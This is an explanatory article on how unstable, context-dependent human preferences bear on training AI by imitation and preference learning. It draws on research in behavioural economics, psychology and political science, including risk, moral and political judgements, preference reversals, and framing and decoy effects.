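# Stability and context dependence of human preferences in training AI by imitation

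## What training on human behaviour assumes about preferences

Imitation-based training builds an AI system from records of what people do or what they judge to be better. Engineers use it when they cannot write the goal down. Nobody has a usable equation for a well-folded shirt or a helpful answer, but most people can fold a shirt, write an answer or pick the better of two replies. The three main forms are behaviour cloning, which copies actions; supervised fine-tuning, which copies written answers; and preference learning, which fits a model to people's comparisons.

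Methods that train AI on human behaviour all draw on human preferences. A preference here is a person's ranking of one option above another, shown in choices, ratings or statements. Economic theory traditionally treats these rankings as fixed, but behavioural scientists have documented for about sixty years that people's answers change with the wording of the question, with the occasion, and sometimes for no visible reason. This disagreement matters for training because the standard methods start by assuming that preferences are fixed.

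### Three methods

Behaviour cloning trains a policy, a rule that turns what a system observes into an action, to predict the action a person took in each recorded situation. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes it as a reduction of imitation to ordinary supervised prediction, with the person's action as the right answer. In robotics, for example, Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, released 3,553 hours of recordings in which human operators steer a two-armed robot through 195 tasks by moving a pair of leader arms that the robot's own arms follow. About 269 of those hours are of T-shirt folding. The policy receives three camera images and the current joint positions, and returns targets for the next thirty steps, roughly one second of movement. The operators are demonstrators,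 people whose actions or written answers serve as training examples.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does the same with text. It takes a language model that has already learned to continue text and trains it further on example answers, which the model learns to predict word by word. More than fifty salaried graduates, mostly from linguistics and other humanities, wrote the prompts and answers by hand for *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (2025), a collection made for a Polish language model.

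In preference learning, a rater sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one, which may still be wrong if the other is worse. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people are asked to compare answers because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. In the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), engineers first use the comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each output a single score. They then adjust the language model by trial and error until its replies score higher.

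These methods are now only part of a language model's later training. Lambert lists a further stage that trains the model on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, so no rater has to judge which answer is better. Large synthetic datasets now work better than hand-written ones for most fine-tuning, and the balance between human and AI judgements in the newest models' preference data is not public. Human variation still affects training, because the models that write the synthetic answers and judgements first learned from people, and because no program can check whether a reply is tactful.

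### Two formulas

Behaviour cloning and SFT share one objective. Training searches for the policy π that makes this sum, the log-likelihood of the data, as large as possible:

Σᵢ Σₕ log π(aᵢₕ | sᵢₕ)

The index i runs over demonstrations and h over the steps within each one. The symbol s stands for what the model can see at that step, and a for what the demonstrator did next. For the robot, s is the camera images and joint positions, and a is the movement. For a language model, s is the prompt together with the answer so far, and a is the next token (a word or a piece of one). In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) state that predicting the next token is behaviour cloning in a world where the only action is to append a token. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) had already used the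 name "imitation learning" for training on good answers, and *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) links several weaknesses of next-token training to long-standing problems with behaviour cloning. SFT differs from a language model's first training mainly in its data and in leaving the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so the model learns to produce answers rather than questions.

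It is worth seeing what the sum rewards when people disagree. Suppose the same state turns up many times and demonstrators chose action A in a share q of those cases, and something else in the rest. If the model gives A the probability p, the average contribution of that state is

q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)

and this expression peaks at p = q. The best-fitting model reproduces the frequencies in the data, whatever caused them. A model that must output a single movement, and that engineers train on squared error, behaves differently: it settles on the mean of the recorded movements, which may be a movement nobody made. (The shirt-folding robot uses a diffusion loss in place of exact log-probabilities, because joint positions are continuous. Its aim is still to match the whole distribution of recorded actions.)

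Preference learning needs a link between scores and choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. Every option has a score u, and the chance that a rater prefers a to b is

P(a over b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

where the exponents are the scores u(a) and u(b). Dividing top and bottom by the first term turns the right-hand side into 1 / (1 + e^−(u(a) − u(b))), so only the difference between the two scores counts, and adding 5 to every score changes nothing. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training picks the scores that make the recorded choices most probable: the loss on each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the reply the rater chose.

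### What the formulas take for granted

The theory of behaviour cloning assumes that a single expert produced all the demonstrations. Foster and colleagues make this assumption and stress that the expert's policy is arbitrary, so it need not be good. Rohatgi and colleagues restate a bound that applies when the model is flexible enough to represent the expert. The squared distance between the model's behaviour and the expert's shrinks in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations, regardless of how long the sequences are. But the bound concerns the distribution that produced the data, so if fifty people produced the data, the "expert" is a blend of all fifty, and more demonstrations bring the model closer to that blend.

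The PLLuM corpus team evidently wanted its writers to write alike. New writers trained on the guidelines for four weeks, and the team met weekly to keep answers consistent. The team did not compute agreement scores because it considered them suited to labelling tasks with fixed answers, not open-ended writing. That is a fair reason, but it leaves no such figure to show how alike the writers became.

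Behaviour cloning also needs the record to contain what the demonstrator was responding to. A finished fold and a crumpled shirt can look much alike in a single image, as Allshire and colleagues note, and the right next move depends on which one it is. The operator remembers which it is, but a policy that sees only the current frame cannot represent someone who acts on memory. Rohatgi and colleagues show that when no available policy matches the expert, as here, errors can grow with the length of the task.

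Preference learning assumes more. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, identify three assumptions in the standard procedure: each rater has a preference about the reply, the task captures it, and pooling the answers recovers the true signal when raters disagree. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) identifies the assumption that a rater can judge a reply on the spot, before anyone has acted on it. Lambert traces part of the problem to reinforcement learning, which was developed around fixed rewards, where the same action in the same state always earns the same number. Raters' preferences drift, even during a single long session of comparing pairs. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) notes that using a single reward model assumes preferences are stable and similar enough to fit one global objective.

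The Bradley–Terry formula also assumes that odds multiply across comparisons, because score gaps add up. If raters favour a over b by 3 to 1, and b over c by 3 to 1, the formula implies that they favour a over c by 9 to 1. Real choices can instead form a cycle, with a preferred to b, b to c and c to a, which no set of scores can reproduce. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, say such cycles arise because different attributes dominate different comparisons.

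Ghafouri and colleagues accept that these assumptions hold reasonably well where raters share an understanding of the criterion, already have a view, and face a task that lets them express it. Choosing between a clearly good reply and a clearly poor one probably meets these conditions. They worry about judgements of harm, political neutrality or emotional support, where developers most want guidance and raters are least likely to already have a settled view.

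### Four kinds of variation

If a dataset has 100 answers to the same comparison and 73 favour option a, that split could have arisen in at least four ways.

The first possibility is random error. Every rater thinks a is somewhat better, but misreads, misjudges or clicks the wrong button about a quarter of the time. Preferences may instead depend on context, with each rater preferring a when busy and b when at leisure, and 73 of the answers coming from busy moments. Preferences may also have changed over time, with all the raters favouring b when collection began and a by the end. Or there may be heterogeneity, meaning lasting differences between people, with 73 raters who would always choose a and 27 who would always choose b.

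The Bradley–Terry formula converts a 73% preference rate into a score gap of about 1, whether the rate reflects random error, context dependence, change over time or differences between people. Further records are needed to tell these apart. Asking the same person again under the same conditions reveals random error, asking in a different situation reveals context dependence, and asking months later reveals change. Detecting differences between people requires several answers from each person and a record of who gave them. Collecting more answers of the same kind corrects only for random error. In the other three cases, a larger dataset gives a more precise estimate of the 73%, which is an average across situations, times or people and not one person's preference in one situation.

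All four plausibly occur together in the shirt-folding recordings. Operators make mistakes, and the right movement depends on the stage of the fold. Operators also improve with practice, enough that Allshire and colleagues kept only the later half of each person's episodes for one set of experiments. Speed and quality vary between operators too. The busiest operator averaged 59 seconds per episode, while another averaged 205 seconds and produced worse folds. Some of this variation reflects skill rather than taste, but a policy trained to copy actions copies both. The dataset is unusual in including anonymous operator identities and collection times, so researchers can at least look for the causes. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, most widely used sets of comparisons lack the repeated items, reworded items or dates needed to do this.

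The categories can be hard to tell apart. In one of the few datasets with repeated items, Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater who had scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They interpret this as a non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question, although it looks like very large random error. The distinction matters because averaging removes error around a preference but can't recover a preference that doesn't exist. Other answers are constructed preferences, which people form when asked. Ghafouri and colleagues grant that a rater who picks option a in three quarters of contexts may have a weak preference worth training on, but they object that the usual noise models treat this rater like one who is guessing or reacting to the order of the options.

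People can change their answers without being inconsistent. For example, someone might want one line during an emergency and three pages the next day. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) responds to the objection that preferences are too unstable to train on by arguing that some are more stable than others. It treats communication style and level of expertise as fairly stable, but says urgency, risk tolerance and the desired depth of information should vary with the situation.

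### Hidden context

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call the common element hidden context, meaning anything that affected a human judgement but is not among the model's inputs. In their hypothetical example, the makers of a chatbot for college applicants ask customers which content they find helpful, including information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. The richer majority gains a little, while the students who needed the grant lose a great deal. Each customer answered sensibly, but the answers depended on income, which was not among the model's inputs.

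Like income, a rater's mood, the day of the week or the instructions can be hidden context. For example, when developers merge comparisons for helpfulness with comparisons for harmlessness, the pooled data no longer show which criterion each rater used. Siththaranjan and colleagues even treat random error as hidden context, a private disturbance that nobody could have recorded. In robotics, *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) gives three similar reasons why one observation may come with several recorded actions: experts differ in style, several actions may be equally good, or something that influenced the expert is missing from the observations.

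A short piece of notation shows why the omission limits what a model can learn. Let z be the hidden context. The frequency of action a in state s is then

P(a | s) = Σ_z P(z | s) · P(a | s, z)

which is a mixture of what people do in each context, weighted by how common that context is. A model that receives only s must give the same output distribution for every z, and the mixture is the best one available. Comparisons work similarly. If u(a, z) is the value of a in context z, and each choice follows those values, the recorded chance of a beating b is the share of contexts in which u(a, z) exceeds u(b, z), with ties counting half. The reward model has to compress all those contexts into one score per reply, a kind of average, and Siththaranjan and colleagues proved which kind. Extra data sharpens the estimate of the mixture or the average without revealing what went into it.

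How hidden a context is depends on how much the input reveals about it. A draft that opens with "Dear hiring committee" makes its purpose nearly explicit, and a model can infer it from the text. A paragraph with no greeting may suit a report or a letter to a friend equally well.

### The draft-comment example

The calculations in later sections use an invented example in which people paste in a draft and ask for comments. The draft is for work in 60% of requests and is personal writing in the other 40%. The data don't record which kind each draft is, and it can't be inferred from the text. The reply can be blunt (listing every fault), gentle (mostly encouraging) or mixed (naming the main faults kindly). The numbers are the value of each reply to the person who asked.

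| Reply | Work (60% of requests) | Personal writing (40% of requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 10 | 0 |
| Mixed | 8 | 8 |
| Gentle | 0 | 10 |

Within each column, everyone agrees, nobody makes mistakes and nothing changes over time, so any disagreement in the data arises because the purpose is missing. The columns could equally stand for two groups of people, or for the same people before and after they changed their minds. Without the column labels, the recorded requests and answers would look the same in all three cases.

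## How much preferences persist over time and differ between people

To find out whether a preference lasts, researchers ask the same people the same question twice and compare the answers. They usually report the test–retest correlation, which is 0 if the first answer doesn't help predict the second, and 1 if everyone keeps the same position relative to everyone else. The correlation is therefore still 1 if everyone becomes more cautious by the same amount.

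In the simplest case each answer is a fixed personal value plus a fresh random error, and

r = V / (V + E)

where V is the variance (a measure of spread) of the personal values across people, and E is the variance of the errors. At r = 0.25 the errors vary three times as much as the people do. The formula also gives a low figure when people barely differ. If 98% of people prefer the same reply, a few slips can bring the correlation close to zero, although nearly everyone gave the same answer both times.

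A low correlation can have the same causes as the 73% split described earlier: bad measurement, a change of mind, the lack of any preference or a change of situation. In the draft-comment example, someone who always wants blunt comments on work and gentle ones on personal writing will choose the same reply on two random occasions only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), close to the 50% expected from a coin toss.

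A third round of questions helps separate real changes in views from measurement error. Suppose neighbouring rounds correlate at 0.6. If views are fixed and only error lowers the correlation, the first and third rounds will also correlate at 0.6. If there is no error and views drift in independent steps, the first and third rounds will correlate at only 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6). But people who answer at random every time also produce correlations that don't fall as the gap between rounds grows, so it is much harder to tell bad measurement from the absence of a preference.

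### Willingness to take risks

The largest body of evidence concerns risk. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, pooled 33 long-running surveys with 358 measures of risk preference and 579,114 respondents. For some measures, people describe themselves. For others, they report their habits, or they choose between gambles or play a simple game of chance.

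| Type of measure | Example | Reliability | Range across areas of life | Average correlation with others of its type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-description | "Are you generally willing to take risks?" | 0.61 | 0.52 to 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Reported habits | Alcoholic drinks in the past week | 0.60 | 0.18 to 0.91 | 0.21 |
| Choices in tasks | Share of risky lotteries chosen | 0.25 | 0.21 to 0.33 | 0.20 |

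The reliability column comes from a model with three parts. Reliability is the share of the differences between people that is not random error. Change is the share of that reliable part that can shift over the years. The remaining part, the stability of change, sets the pace: it is the fraction of the changeable part that carries over from one year to the next. After t years the model predicts a correlation of

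r(t) = reliability × (change × (stabilityᵗ − 1) + 1)

At t = 0 this equals the reliability, and after a very long time it levels off at reliability × (1 − change). With invented values of 0.60 for reliability, 0.4 for the change share and 0.8 for yearly stability, the correlation is 0.55 after one year and 0.44 after five, and it never falls below 0.36. With a reliability of 0.25 and the other values unchanged, the curve starts at 0.25 and levels off at 0.15. Bagaïni and colleagues found that the change and stability parts were broadly similar for all three types of measure. Task choices differ because they start at a lower correlation, so most of their instability is present on the first day, before anyone's taste has had time to change.

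Self-descriptions are more stable in middle age than among the young or the old, and so are smoking, drinking and drug use. The stability of task choices shows no noticeable pattern with age. Unobserved features of the individual surveys, such as the quality of data collection, accounted for 18.8% of the variation in retest correlations, more than the area of life (13.5%) or the time between rounds (6.8%).

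The low figure for task choices is a concern for training on choices, because comparing two replies is more like picking a lottery than describing oneself. If the 0.25 figure also applied to raters, a rater's score would correlate at only 0.5 (the square root of 0.25) with that rater's lasting tendency. Most of the tasks pool several choices, so a single comparison would probably be an even weaker guide to that tendency.

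Asking people to describe themselves does not settle what their risk preferences are, because different measures of risk preference agree only weakly. Any two measures correlate at 0.17 on average, and measures of different types correlate at about 0.1 or less. Measurement error alone does not explain this, because a self-description with a reliability of 0.61 and a task with a reliability of 0.25 could still correlate at up to √(0.61 × 0.25), or about 0.39, if they measured the same trait. Bagaïni and colleagues suggest that habits depend partly on opportunity (reckless driving requires a car), that lottery tasks also test numeracy, and that tightly structured tasks may override individual tendencies. A system that learned a person's appetite for risk from their choices could therefore reach a different estimate from one that learned it from their self-description, even with plenty of data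 on both.

The comparison is limited because gambles for small sums differ from chatbot replies, and because reliability measures how well people can be told apart. A large group's average choice can be steady even when its members' positions within the group change. The low reliability figure is therefore a bigger problem for a system that tries to learn what each person wants than for one that learns what people choose on average.

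### Moral judgements a week apart

Moral judgements ought to be more stable than a taste for gambling, since most people expect a reason from someone who condemns capital punishment on Monday and accepts it on Tuesday, but not from a diner who orders pasta one day and pizza the next. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) measured how stable moral judgements are using six dilemmas in which an agent can sacrifice one person to save five. They asked 288 people, mostly in the UK, to rate each act from "definitely should do it" (1) to "definitely should not do it" (7), and to do so again six to eight days later. They changed the characters' names between rounds to make people less likely to remember the dilemmas.

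The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.66 on average, just under the 0.70 that test designers conventionally accept. About half of all ratings changed, by nearly two points on average. Some 14% crossed the midpoint, meaning that the person switched between leaning towards the act and leaning against it. These reversals averaged 3.6 points on a scale that spans six. The share of ratings that reversed ranged from 8% to 20% depending on the dilemma. The reversals were spread across many participants, with 54% reversing at least once, most of them on only one or two dilemmas.

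Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also examined whether people had good reasons for changing their ratings. Participants had a week to think, and some discussed the dilemmas with others. The researchers brought 241 participants back for a third round, assuming that a reasoned change of mind should last. The odds of a rating changing between the second and third rounds were about three times as high if it had already changed between the first and second. For changes of side, the odds were nearly five times as high. Only 16% of participants said that thinking or discussion had changed their mind about any of the dilemmas, and these people accounted for less than a fifth of the changes. Scores on tests of open-mindedness and reflection were weak predictors of who would change.

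The third-round results are evidence against people having changed their answers for reasons, but they don't show that people had no view. One odd answer in the second round produces two changes, the first to the odd answer and the second back from it, so steady views with some noise would give the same result. The dilemmas are also artificial, and people are not always good judges of why they changed an answer. Still, a developer who collected each judgement only once would have recorded the opposite verdict for about one in seven of them by asking a week later. People who decide repeatedly which patient should get a donated kidney also reverse some of their decisions.

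### Political opinions and non-attitudes

Political scientists have argued for sixty years about whether unstable answers conceal real opinions. The argument began with Philip Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), which drew on interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, about 65% of people took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected by chance. On one question, about leaving electric power and housing to private business, answers four years apart agreed about as well as answers two years apart. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the answers four years apart should have agreed less. Converse concluded that a minority held firm views and that the rest had non-attitudes and in effect answered at random.

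This was hard to settle because two different explanations can predict the same rate of repeated answers. Suppose 30% of people have firm views and the other 70% choose between two answers at random. Then 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5, or 65%, will give the same answer twice. If everyone instead has a firm view but reports it wrongly 22.6% of the time, the share is 0.774² + 0.226², which is also 65%. A third interview doesn't help, since under both explanations 47.5% of people will give the same answer all three times.

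Critics of Converse took the second view and blamed the questions. In *The Strength of Issues* (2008), Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder averaged each person's answers to many questions on the same broad subject and found that the averages were far more stable than the single answers. This is what one would expect if errors cancel out. If k questions all measure the same thing with independent errors, and each has a retest correlation of r, their average has a retest correlation of

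k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Ten questions that each manage only 0.4 give an average that reaches 0.87.

However, a stable average does not show that people have an opinion on each question. Someone who generally favors small government but has never thought about electric power would have a stable average but give unstable answers about electric power. Using decades of American and British panel surveys, Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019) found that people hold stable views mainly when they know which positions go together ideologically and agree with their own party. They estimated that only 20–40% of Americans have stable views on many policy issues. Kiley and Vaisey (2020) examined 183 questions from an American panel, and their findings partly support both sides. Few changes in people's answers lasted, and most were either temporary departures from a settled position or error.

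For training, answers to single questions matter more than averages over many questions, because a reward model has to score a particular reply. A rater's general leaning, such as a taste for short answers, does little to predict whether that rater will find the reply politically neutral.

### Values and patience

Broad values are somewhat more stable over time than opinions on single policies, though not uniformly. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire asks people how far they agree with general statements about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite two sets of retest correlations for it, one ranging from 0.68 to 0.82 and the other from 0.46 to 0.75. In both sets, purity was the most stable and fairness the least.

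Time preferences, people's willingness to wait for a larger reward, are among the more stable preferences. Arfer and Luhmann (2017), in *Time-Preference Tests Fail to Predict Behavior Related to Self-control*, gave 181 Americans six short tests of patience, and 93 of them took the tests again a month later. The scores correlated at roughly 0.8. Earlier work they cite found a correlation of 0.71 over a year, and another group of people offered identical choices a year apart chose the same way 73% of the time. Four of the six tests consisted of choices between two rewards, so measuring preferences through choices doesn't always produce correlations as low as the 0.25 that Bagaïni and colleagues found for risk. People may find it easier to choose consistently between $47 today and $50 next month than between two gambles.

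Although scores on patience tests were stable, they were not much use for predicting other behaviour. Arfer and Luhmann used them to predict behaviour that seems to call for patience, including smoking, exercise, flossing, saving and credit-card debt. When they checked the predictions on people whose data they had not used to fit the model, the tests did essentially no better than guessing the average or the most common answer. Predictions were also poor in a second study with 7,127 people and 40 outcomes, even though many of the outcomes were significantly related to patience. So a model could accurately reproduce someone's choices on a test for months and still predict their other behaviour poorly.

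### What changes preferences

Some changes in preferences come with age. In the survey data on risk, young adults' self-descriptions change more than those of middle-aged people, and patience is highest in middle age. Comparing people of different ages at one time can't separate the effects of growing older from those of being born in a different decade, but Bagaïni and colleagues followed the same people over time, which makes their result on stability easier to interpret.

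Experience also affects preferences. People often do not know whether they like something until they have tried it, and they tend to grow fonder of things just from seeing them. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* (Hornsby and Love, 2020) cites data on 283,000 British shoppers, who became more likely to repeat a purchase the more often they had already repeated it. Each purchase may strengthen the habit, but the same pattern would appear if shoppers' preferences never changed, because those with the longest runs of repeats are disproportionately those who liked the product best from the start.

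Research on whether choosing changes preferences has had the same ambiguity for decades. In the free-choice experiment, which the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, people rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually rises and the rejected item's falls, and psychologists call the resulting gap spreading. The standard explanation was cognitive dissonance, in which people feel uncomfortable about having given up something attractive and relieve the discomfort by deciding that it was less attractive than they had thought.

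*How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (Chen and Risen, 2010) showed that the experiment can produce spreading when no preference has changed. Suppose someone rates two art prints 7, but the ratings are noisy and the person's true values are 6.5 and 7.5. They then choose the print they like more 80% of the time. The second ratings are also noisy but match the true values on average, so the chosen print will outscore the rejected one by an average of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1, or 0.6 points. This gap appears because the choice is evidence of which print the person already liked more.

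Their simplest illustration uses a study in which four-year-olds chose between two of three equally rated stickers, say A over B, and then between the rejected B and the third sticker, C. The children picked B only 37% of the time, which the original researchers took as a sign that rejecting B had made them like it less. But children with fixed preferences should also pick B about a third of the time, rather than half, because C ranks above B in two of the three possible rankings that put A above B (ABC, ACB and CAB).

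Chen and Risen then tested the idea on 80 students, who ranked fifteen art prints twice. As in the classic experiment, half of them chose between their seventh- and ninth-ranked prints before ranking the prints again, and spreading averaged 2.20 places. The other half made that choice only after the second ranking, when it could no longer affect the result, and spreading still averaged 1.75 places. The difference was not statistically significant. In a second experiment, with 100 students who knew they would get the print they chose, the averages were 1.94 and 0.94 places, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

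Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated the classic experiment 10,000 times with preferences that never changed. Hard choices produced clear spreading and easy choices almost none, just as dissonance theory predicts. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, argue that Chen and Risen's theorem is wrong as stated and holds only in a restricted form. Their objection does not make the classic experiment valid, because the students who chose last showed the artificial spreading directly.

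Researchers have since corrected the design in two main ways. Some subtract the spreading found in people who choose last. Others use blind choices, in which people believe they are choosing but cannot see the options, so their choices can't reflect existing preferences. Izuma and Murayama combined four corrected studies and found an effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier summary of uncorrected studies. The estimate rose to 0.40 when *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) pooled 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants, and it found no sign that unpublished failures explained the effect.

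The effect does not always appear. *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) tested for it using lotteries that paid real money. People first chose between a target lottery and another that was randomly assigned to be plainly better or plainly worse, so nearly everyone in one group chose the target and nearly everyone in the other rejected it. Both groups then chose between the same targets and new lotteries that involved a trade-off. Among the 586 people analyzed, those who had earlier chosen the targets picked them 6.05 times out of eight, and those who had rejected them picked them 6.02 times.

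These results are compatible. A lottery's odds and prizes are known, so a past choice has little room to change how people value it, and people have nothing to regret when their first choice was obvious. Holiday destinations and art prints are vaguer, and politics may be too. Hornsby and Love had people choose between two candidates on trivial grounds, such as whether the candidate liked cats or dogs. These people were then more likely to agree with a policy, whether left-wing or right-wing, when they learned that their candidate supported it, though some may have been backing their candidate more than changing their minds. Raters who compare chatbot replies also face vague options with real trade-offs, so the studies that found an effect are probably the closer guide. If so, a rater's earlier comparisons partly shape the later ones, and the dataset reflects preferences that the rating work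 helped to form.

### How much people differ

Preferences also differ between people, and the best global evidence comes from Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018). For their Global Preference Survey, they asked 80,000 people in 76 countries about patience, risk-taking, altruism, trust, and the readiness to return favours and to punish unfair treatment. They had checked the questions against behaviour in experiments. Many of the most patient populations live in Europe or the English-speaking world, while risk-taking is especially common in Africa and the Middle East.

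But most of the variation lies within countries. Differences between national averages account for roughly a tenth of the total, a little more for patience and less for some of the other traits. Age, gender and cognitive ability explain some of the variation within countries, though Falk and colleagues found that these relationships also differ partly between countries.

Some of that within-country variation is error, because a single survey can't distinguish a lasting difference from a temporary one. For risk preferences, if only 60% of the variation between individuals is reliable and a tenth of the total lies between countries, then countries account for about a sixth of the reliable part (0.10 / 0.60), and the other five sixths lies between people in the same country. A developer who recruits raters from many countries will capture some real differences in preference, but nationality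 is little help in predicting what an individual rater prefers.

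## How the question and the situation change what people choose

A person can rank the same two options in opposite orders within an hour, depending on how they are asked. The standard theory of rational choice rules this out because it requires that a ranking not depend on how the options are described (description invariance) or on the method of asking (procedure invariance). *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) points out that if either requirement fails, a person's choices can't be treated as attempts to maximize a score on a single scale. Reward models are based on the assumption that such a scale exists.

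### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Two bets are worth almost the same on average. The safe bet has a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average of $3.95. The long shot has a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an average of $3.94.

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 students pairs of imaginary bets like these and asked which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket for each bet. Someone who would rather play the safe bet should ask more for it, but when students had chosen the safe bet, they put a higher price on the long shot 83% of the time. The opposite, choosing the long shot and then pricing the safe bet higher, happened only 6% of the time. This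 pattern is called preference reversal.

Careless answers can't explain these reversals. Suppose that a share p of true preferences favour the safe bet, and that students make mistakes at one fixed rate when choosing and another when pricing. Whatever the two error rates are, p(1 − p) would have to equal 0.295 to produce the students' answers, which is impossible because it never exceeds 0.25. At p = 0.5, the closest possible value, the two kinds of inconsistency should be equally common, but they made up 42.5% and 3.1% of all the answers. Indifference can't explain the reversals either, since students reported equally strong preferences whether or not they went on to reverse them.

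Reversals were less frequent, but still more common in one direction than the other, when a different group named the most they would pay for a bet (51% against 27%). The imbalance also held when 14 students received long individual instructions and played for real money (56% against 11%). One of these students, whose prices and interview transcript Lichtenstein and Slovic released, chose the safe bet all three times but finally priced it at 400 points and the long shot at 550. Someone could sell him the long shot for 550 points, let him swap it for the safe bet he prefers, and buy that back for 400. He would end up with no bet and 150 fewer points, and the same trades could then be repeated.

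The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that psychologists had produced the effect through poor methods. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they reported experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They raised the stakes, let people say that they were indifferent, and controlled for the order of the tasks, for bargaining habits, and for the possibility that people behave oddly in front of psychologists, but the reversals remained. Slovic describes several later attempts by economists. In one, the economist laid the money on the desk in front of each participant, which made reversals somewhat less common but did not eliminate them.

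In 1990, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman found most of the explanation for preference reversals by offering people a sure sum of money that fell between the prices they had put on two bets. Suppose someone chooses a safe bet over a long shot, but prices the safe bet at $3.80 and the long shot at $6. The experimenters then ask them to choose between $5 and each bet. If they prefer $5 to the long shot, their $6 price was too high. If they prefer the long shot to $5, and $5 to the safe bet, their choices are circular, because they also chose the safe bet over the long shot. Only 10% of reversals involved circular choices, while nearly two thirds came from overpricing the long shot.

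The likely reason is that a price is an amount of money, so setting one draws attention to the amount a bet can win. People start from the $16 prize and don't lower their price enough to account for the poor odds. If so, reversals should be rarer when the prizes are not money, and they fell from 41% to 24% with prizes such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners. The explanation also predicts reversals when there is no risk. When people were offered $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, they chose the earlier payment 74% of the time but put a higher price on the later one 75% of the time.

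Slovic also reports a problem in which people chose between two road-safety programmes, and 67% took the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled it in to make the programmes equally good. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. Choosing seems to favour the option that is better on the most important feature, because that reason is easy to defend. A developer who asks some raters to pick between replies and others to score them could therefore get two different rankings of the same replies, even if the raters were identical.

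### Descriptions, order and extra options

Describing the same options differently can change which one people choose, which violates description invariance. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) discuss the best-known example, in which a disease threatens to kill 600 people. Given a choice between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, 72% of respondents took the certain option. Other respondents chose between the same two programmes, described as 400 people dying for certain and a one-third chance that nobody would die. In this group, 78% took the gamble.

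People's answers can depend on which question came before, even though they should not. This is called an order effect. In a 1948 American survey, about 37% of people said they would let reporters from Communist countries work freely in the United States when asked this first. The figure was 73% among people who had just said whether Communist countries should admit American reporters. The earlier question probably made people think about fairness.

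In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Klein, Ratliff and colleagues repeated the disease problem and an updated version of the reporter question with 6,344 people in 36 samples. Both effects appeared again, although the framing effect was about half as large as in the original experiment.

Adding an option can also affect what people choose. If someone prefers a to b, adding c may give them a new favourite, but it should not make them prefer b to a. Similarly, in a group, a new option can draw people away from the old ones, but it should not increase the share of people who choose either of them.

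A decoy is an option that is clearly worse than one of the others, the target, but not clearly worse than the rest. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (*The Limits of Attraction*, 2014) offered people a 73% chance of $197 or a 28% chance of $516, and 14% took the second gamble. Other participants could also choose a 23% chance of $507, which is worse than the second gamble in both respects. Almost nobody chose it, but the share taking the second gamble doubled to 28%.

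The compromise effect occurs when adding an extreme option, rather than an inferior one, makes the middle option more popular. In a 1992 experiment by Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky, people split evenly between cameras at $170 and $240. When the choice included a $470 model, 57% took the $240 camera and 22% took the cheapest.

Decoys have a much weaker replication record than framing. When Frederick and colleagues repeated their gambles but showed the odds as the shaded part of a wheel instead of a percentage, the decoy raised the target's share only from 24% to 26%. In a second set of gambles, the decoy raised the target's share from 21% to 37% with numbers and from 34% to 35% with wheels. They also ran 27 studies in which people could taste a drink, look at a photograph or otherwise judge at least one feature without a number, and none showed a significant decoy effect. Yang and Lynn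 (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, found 11 reliable effects in 91 attempts, and the effects were smaller when words or pictures distinguished the options.

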